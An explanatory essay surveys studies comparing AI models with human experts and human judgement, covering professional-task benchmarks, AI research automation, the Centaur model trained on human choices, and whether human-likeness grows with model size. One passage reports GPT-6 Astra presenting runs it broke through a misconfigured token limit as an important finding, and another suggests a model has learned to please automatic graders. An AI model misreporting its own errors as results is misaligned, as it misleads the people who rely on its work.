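On tests with fixed answers, leading models now match or beat experts. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* reports that the best models outscored experts who took some of these tests under time limits. It also cautions that models don't exceed experts in every respect, and work without fixed answers shows why.

Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, built a test called MKA from 200 professional tasks that would each take a specialist three to eight hours. In one task, the model has to find doors and windows that don't match across the floor plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did best, meeting 56.6% of the harder criteria. That figure is a weighted average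 across tasks, so it doesn't mean that over half the projects were correct.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace, about the same information as a new employee, and one attempt without help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output. The models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the organisation's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information, while a human designer made a simple one.

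GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a trial experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Klein's lieutenant, by contrast, took an odd result as a sign that he had misunderstood the situation.

Hong and colleagues dropped one simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models fell short in the November test, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index. The tests covered only a few tasks at one organisation, which also set the standard, but they show that the models with the highest benchmark scores can still fall short on ordinary office work.

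Research depends even more on deciding what is worth doing. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Authors may also prefer their own approach, though they know the problem best.

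Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, ran a larger experiment that used a score instead of authors' opinions. They asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

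OpenAI's research agents have improved quickly but unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Writing such code takes more than judgement, so the agents' weaknesses aren't limited to judgement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents still have trouble planning experiments and that seemingly finished work often needs substantial correction.

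*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the study, reports that OpenAI's researchers also said people had supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but he was not at all sure this would last.

Users of GPT-6.2 Astra describe a similar split. Mowshowitz says it has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but then fails to work out what the user wanted. He collected praise from several mathematicians and programmers, but nobody in a 30-person company that tried it on everyday work loved it. These are anecdotes, and some users disagree. But Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so success in that test's unfamiliar games evidently doesn't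 guarantee good sense about an ordinary request.

Mowshowitz suspects that the model has become good at whatever an automatic grader rewards. That fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition, because reinforcement learning gives quick feedback only on what a grader can check.

None of these studies of real work isolates the effect of size.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Models can reach the right answer by a different rule than people use. In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave models simple puzzles in the style of ARC and asked them to state the rule they had used. Given the puzzles as text, some models solved as many as people did. But the models' rules relied on accidental details of the grids more often than people's rules did, and less often described the idea behind the puzzle.

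In *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a model they trained on human behavior to try to make it behave like a person. They collected 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than ten million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. In one typical task, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn which pays better.

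The team started from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and used LoRA to add and train about 0.15% as many new parameters. The loss counted only errors in predicting the participants' choices, so the model learned to predict what people would do, whether or not they chose well.

Centaur's average loss was 0.44 on participants whose data was left out of its training, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the psychological models designed for each task. These losses mean that the models typically gave the option the person chose a probability of 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, added a third option or tested it on a kind of reasoning problem absent from its training. A version based on a Llama model with eight billion parameters did well on familiar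 experiments but transferred less reliably to new ones. So size helped with transfer, but the large model still needed training on human choices to beat the psychologists' models.

Critics doubt that good predictions make Centaur a model of the mind. It learned which choices people make without learning the limits that shape those choices. In a memory test by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. They also got it to produce one-millisecond responses in a test of reaction times.

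Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur needed to understand the tasks to predict people's choices. They removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always pick the same option, which a human participant would have followed. Centaur's predictions got worse, but on some tasks they still matched people's original choices better than the psychological models' predictions did. This is probably because the text given to Centaur includes each person's earlier choices, and people tend to repeat themselves or switch in regular ways. A model can use these patterns to predict choices without understanding the task.

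In Centaur's main test, the model predicts each choice after seeing the person's real earlier choices. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues reported that when Centaur had to complete a whole task on its own, building on its own earlier choices, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. Centaur therefore predicts a person's next choice well but cannot yet reliably stand in for a participant. Standing in for a participant matters more for a model of judgement, because a person facing a new decision has no record of someone else's choices to continue.

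### Whether likeness grows with size

Reading times give the clearest evidence that larger models are not always more human-like. People spend longer on words they don't expect. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is a language model's loss on that word, in bits. If a language model's predictions match people's expectations, its surprisals should predict how long people look at each word.

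In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler compared 13 models of different sizes from two families. In both families, the larger models were better at predicting the next word but worse at predicting human reading times, because they had become better than people at predicting the next word. The largest errors came at names. A large model's training text has often included the full name of a minor politician, so the model predicts the surname easily, while most readers slow down at it.

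Oh and Schuler then followed models through training and found that the fit to reading times was best after about two billion tokens. That is ten times what Patel estimates a person reads and hears by adulthood, but a tiny part of a modern training set. Further training made the fit worse, especially in larger models. In 2024, they and Shisen Yue traced much of the effect to rare words, which large models with a lot of training predict too well.

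In 2025, Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues took predictions from the middle layers of each network instead of the last one. These predictions fitted human reading at least as well in large models as in small ones. A large model may therefore form fairly human expectations before it reaches its final, less human prediction. But the researchers choose the layer afterwards, and only the last layer determines what the model writes.

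The choice of measure can reverse the result. Changjiang Gao and colleagues (2025) compared which earlier words models relied on with where readers' eyes jumped back and with the readers' brain activity. The models had between 774 million and 65 billion parameters. By this measure, larger models were more like people, while training the models to follow instructions made no clear difference.

On problems with a tempting wrong answer, larger models have made more human-like mistakes, while additional training has reduced those mistakes. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the answer is five. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave problems like this to a series of OpenAI models. The early, small models mostly gave irrelevant answers. The larger versions of GPT-3 increasingly gave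 the same wrong answers as people. ChatGPT, which had additional training, did better than people and mostly answered correctly even when the researchers prevented it from writing out its reasoning.

Larger models seem to make moral judgements more like people's, up to a point. Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto (2025) gave 52 models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Among open-weight models, larger ones were closer to the human answers, and those above ten billion parameters were fairly close. But newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models applied one principle, such as saving the larger group, more strictly than people do.

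Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots could also be less consistent than people on moral questions. Their advice sometimes changed when the same dilemma was reworded so that "yes" meant the opposite action, because they tended to answer "no". They also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Cheung and colleagues traced these biases to post-training, since a model without it did not show them. Post-training can therefore make a model's judgement less human without any change in size.

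The best controlled evidence on training comes from vision. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) compared neural networks with millions of answers from people who had picked the odd one out of three pictures. A network's size and design had almost no effect on how often it agreed with people. Its training data and objective mattered much more. In a 2025 follow-up, the team trained networks to reproduce human judgements of similarity. The networks then agreed with people more often and got better at learning new categories from a few examples and at recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of image.

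The cause of chatbots' improved social judgement is harder to identify. In 2024, Michal Kosinski published results on 40 stories in which a character holds a false belief, such as thinking that a bag of popcorn contains chocolate because it is labelled "chocolate". A model solved a story only if it answered correctly on that story and on seven variations of it. The oldest models solved none, GPT-3.5 solved 20% and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman had earlier shown that GPT-3.5 could fail after trivial changes, such as making the bag transparent. GPT-4 was probably larger than GPT-3.5, but it also had different data and more post-training, and OpenAI has not published a version in which only one of these changed.
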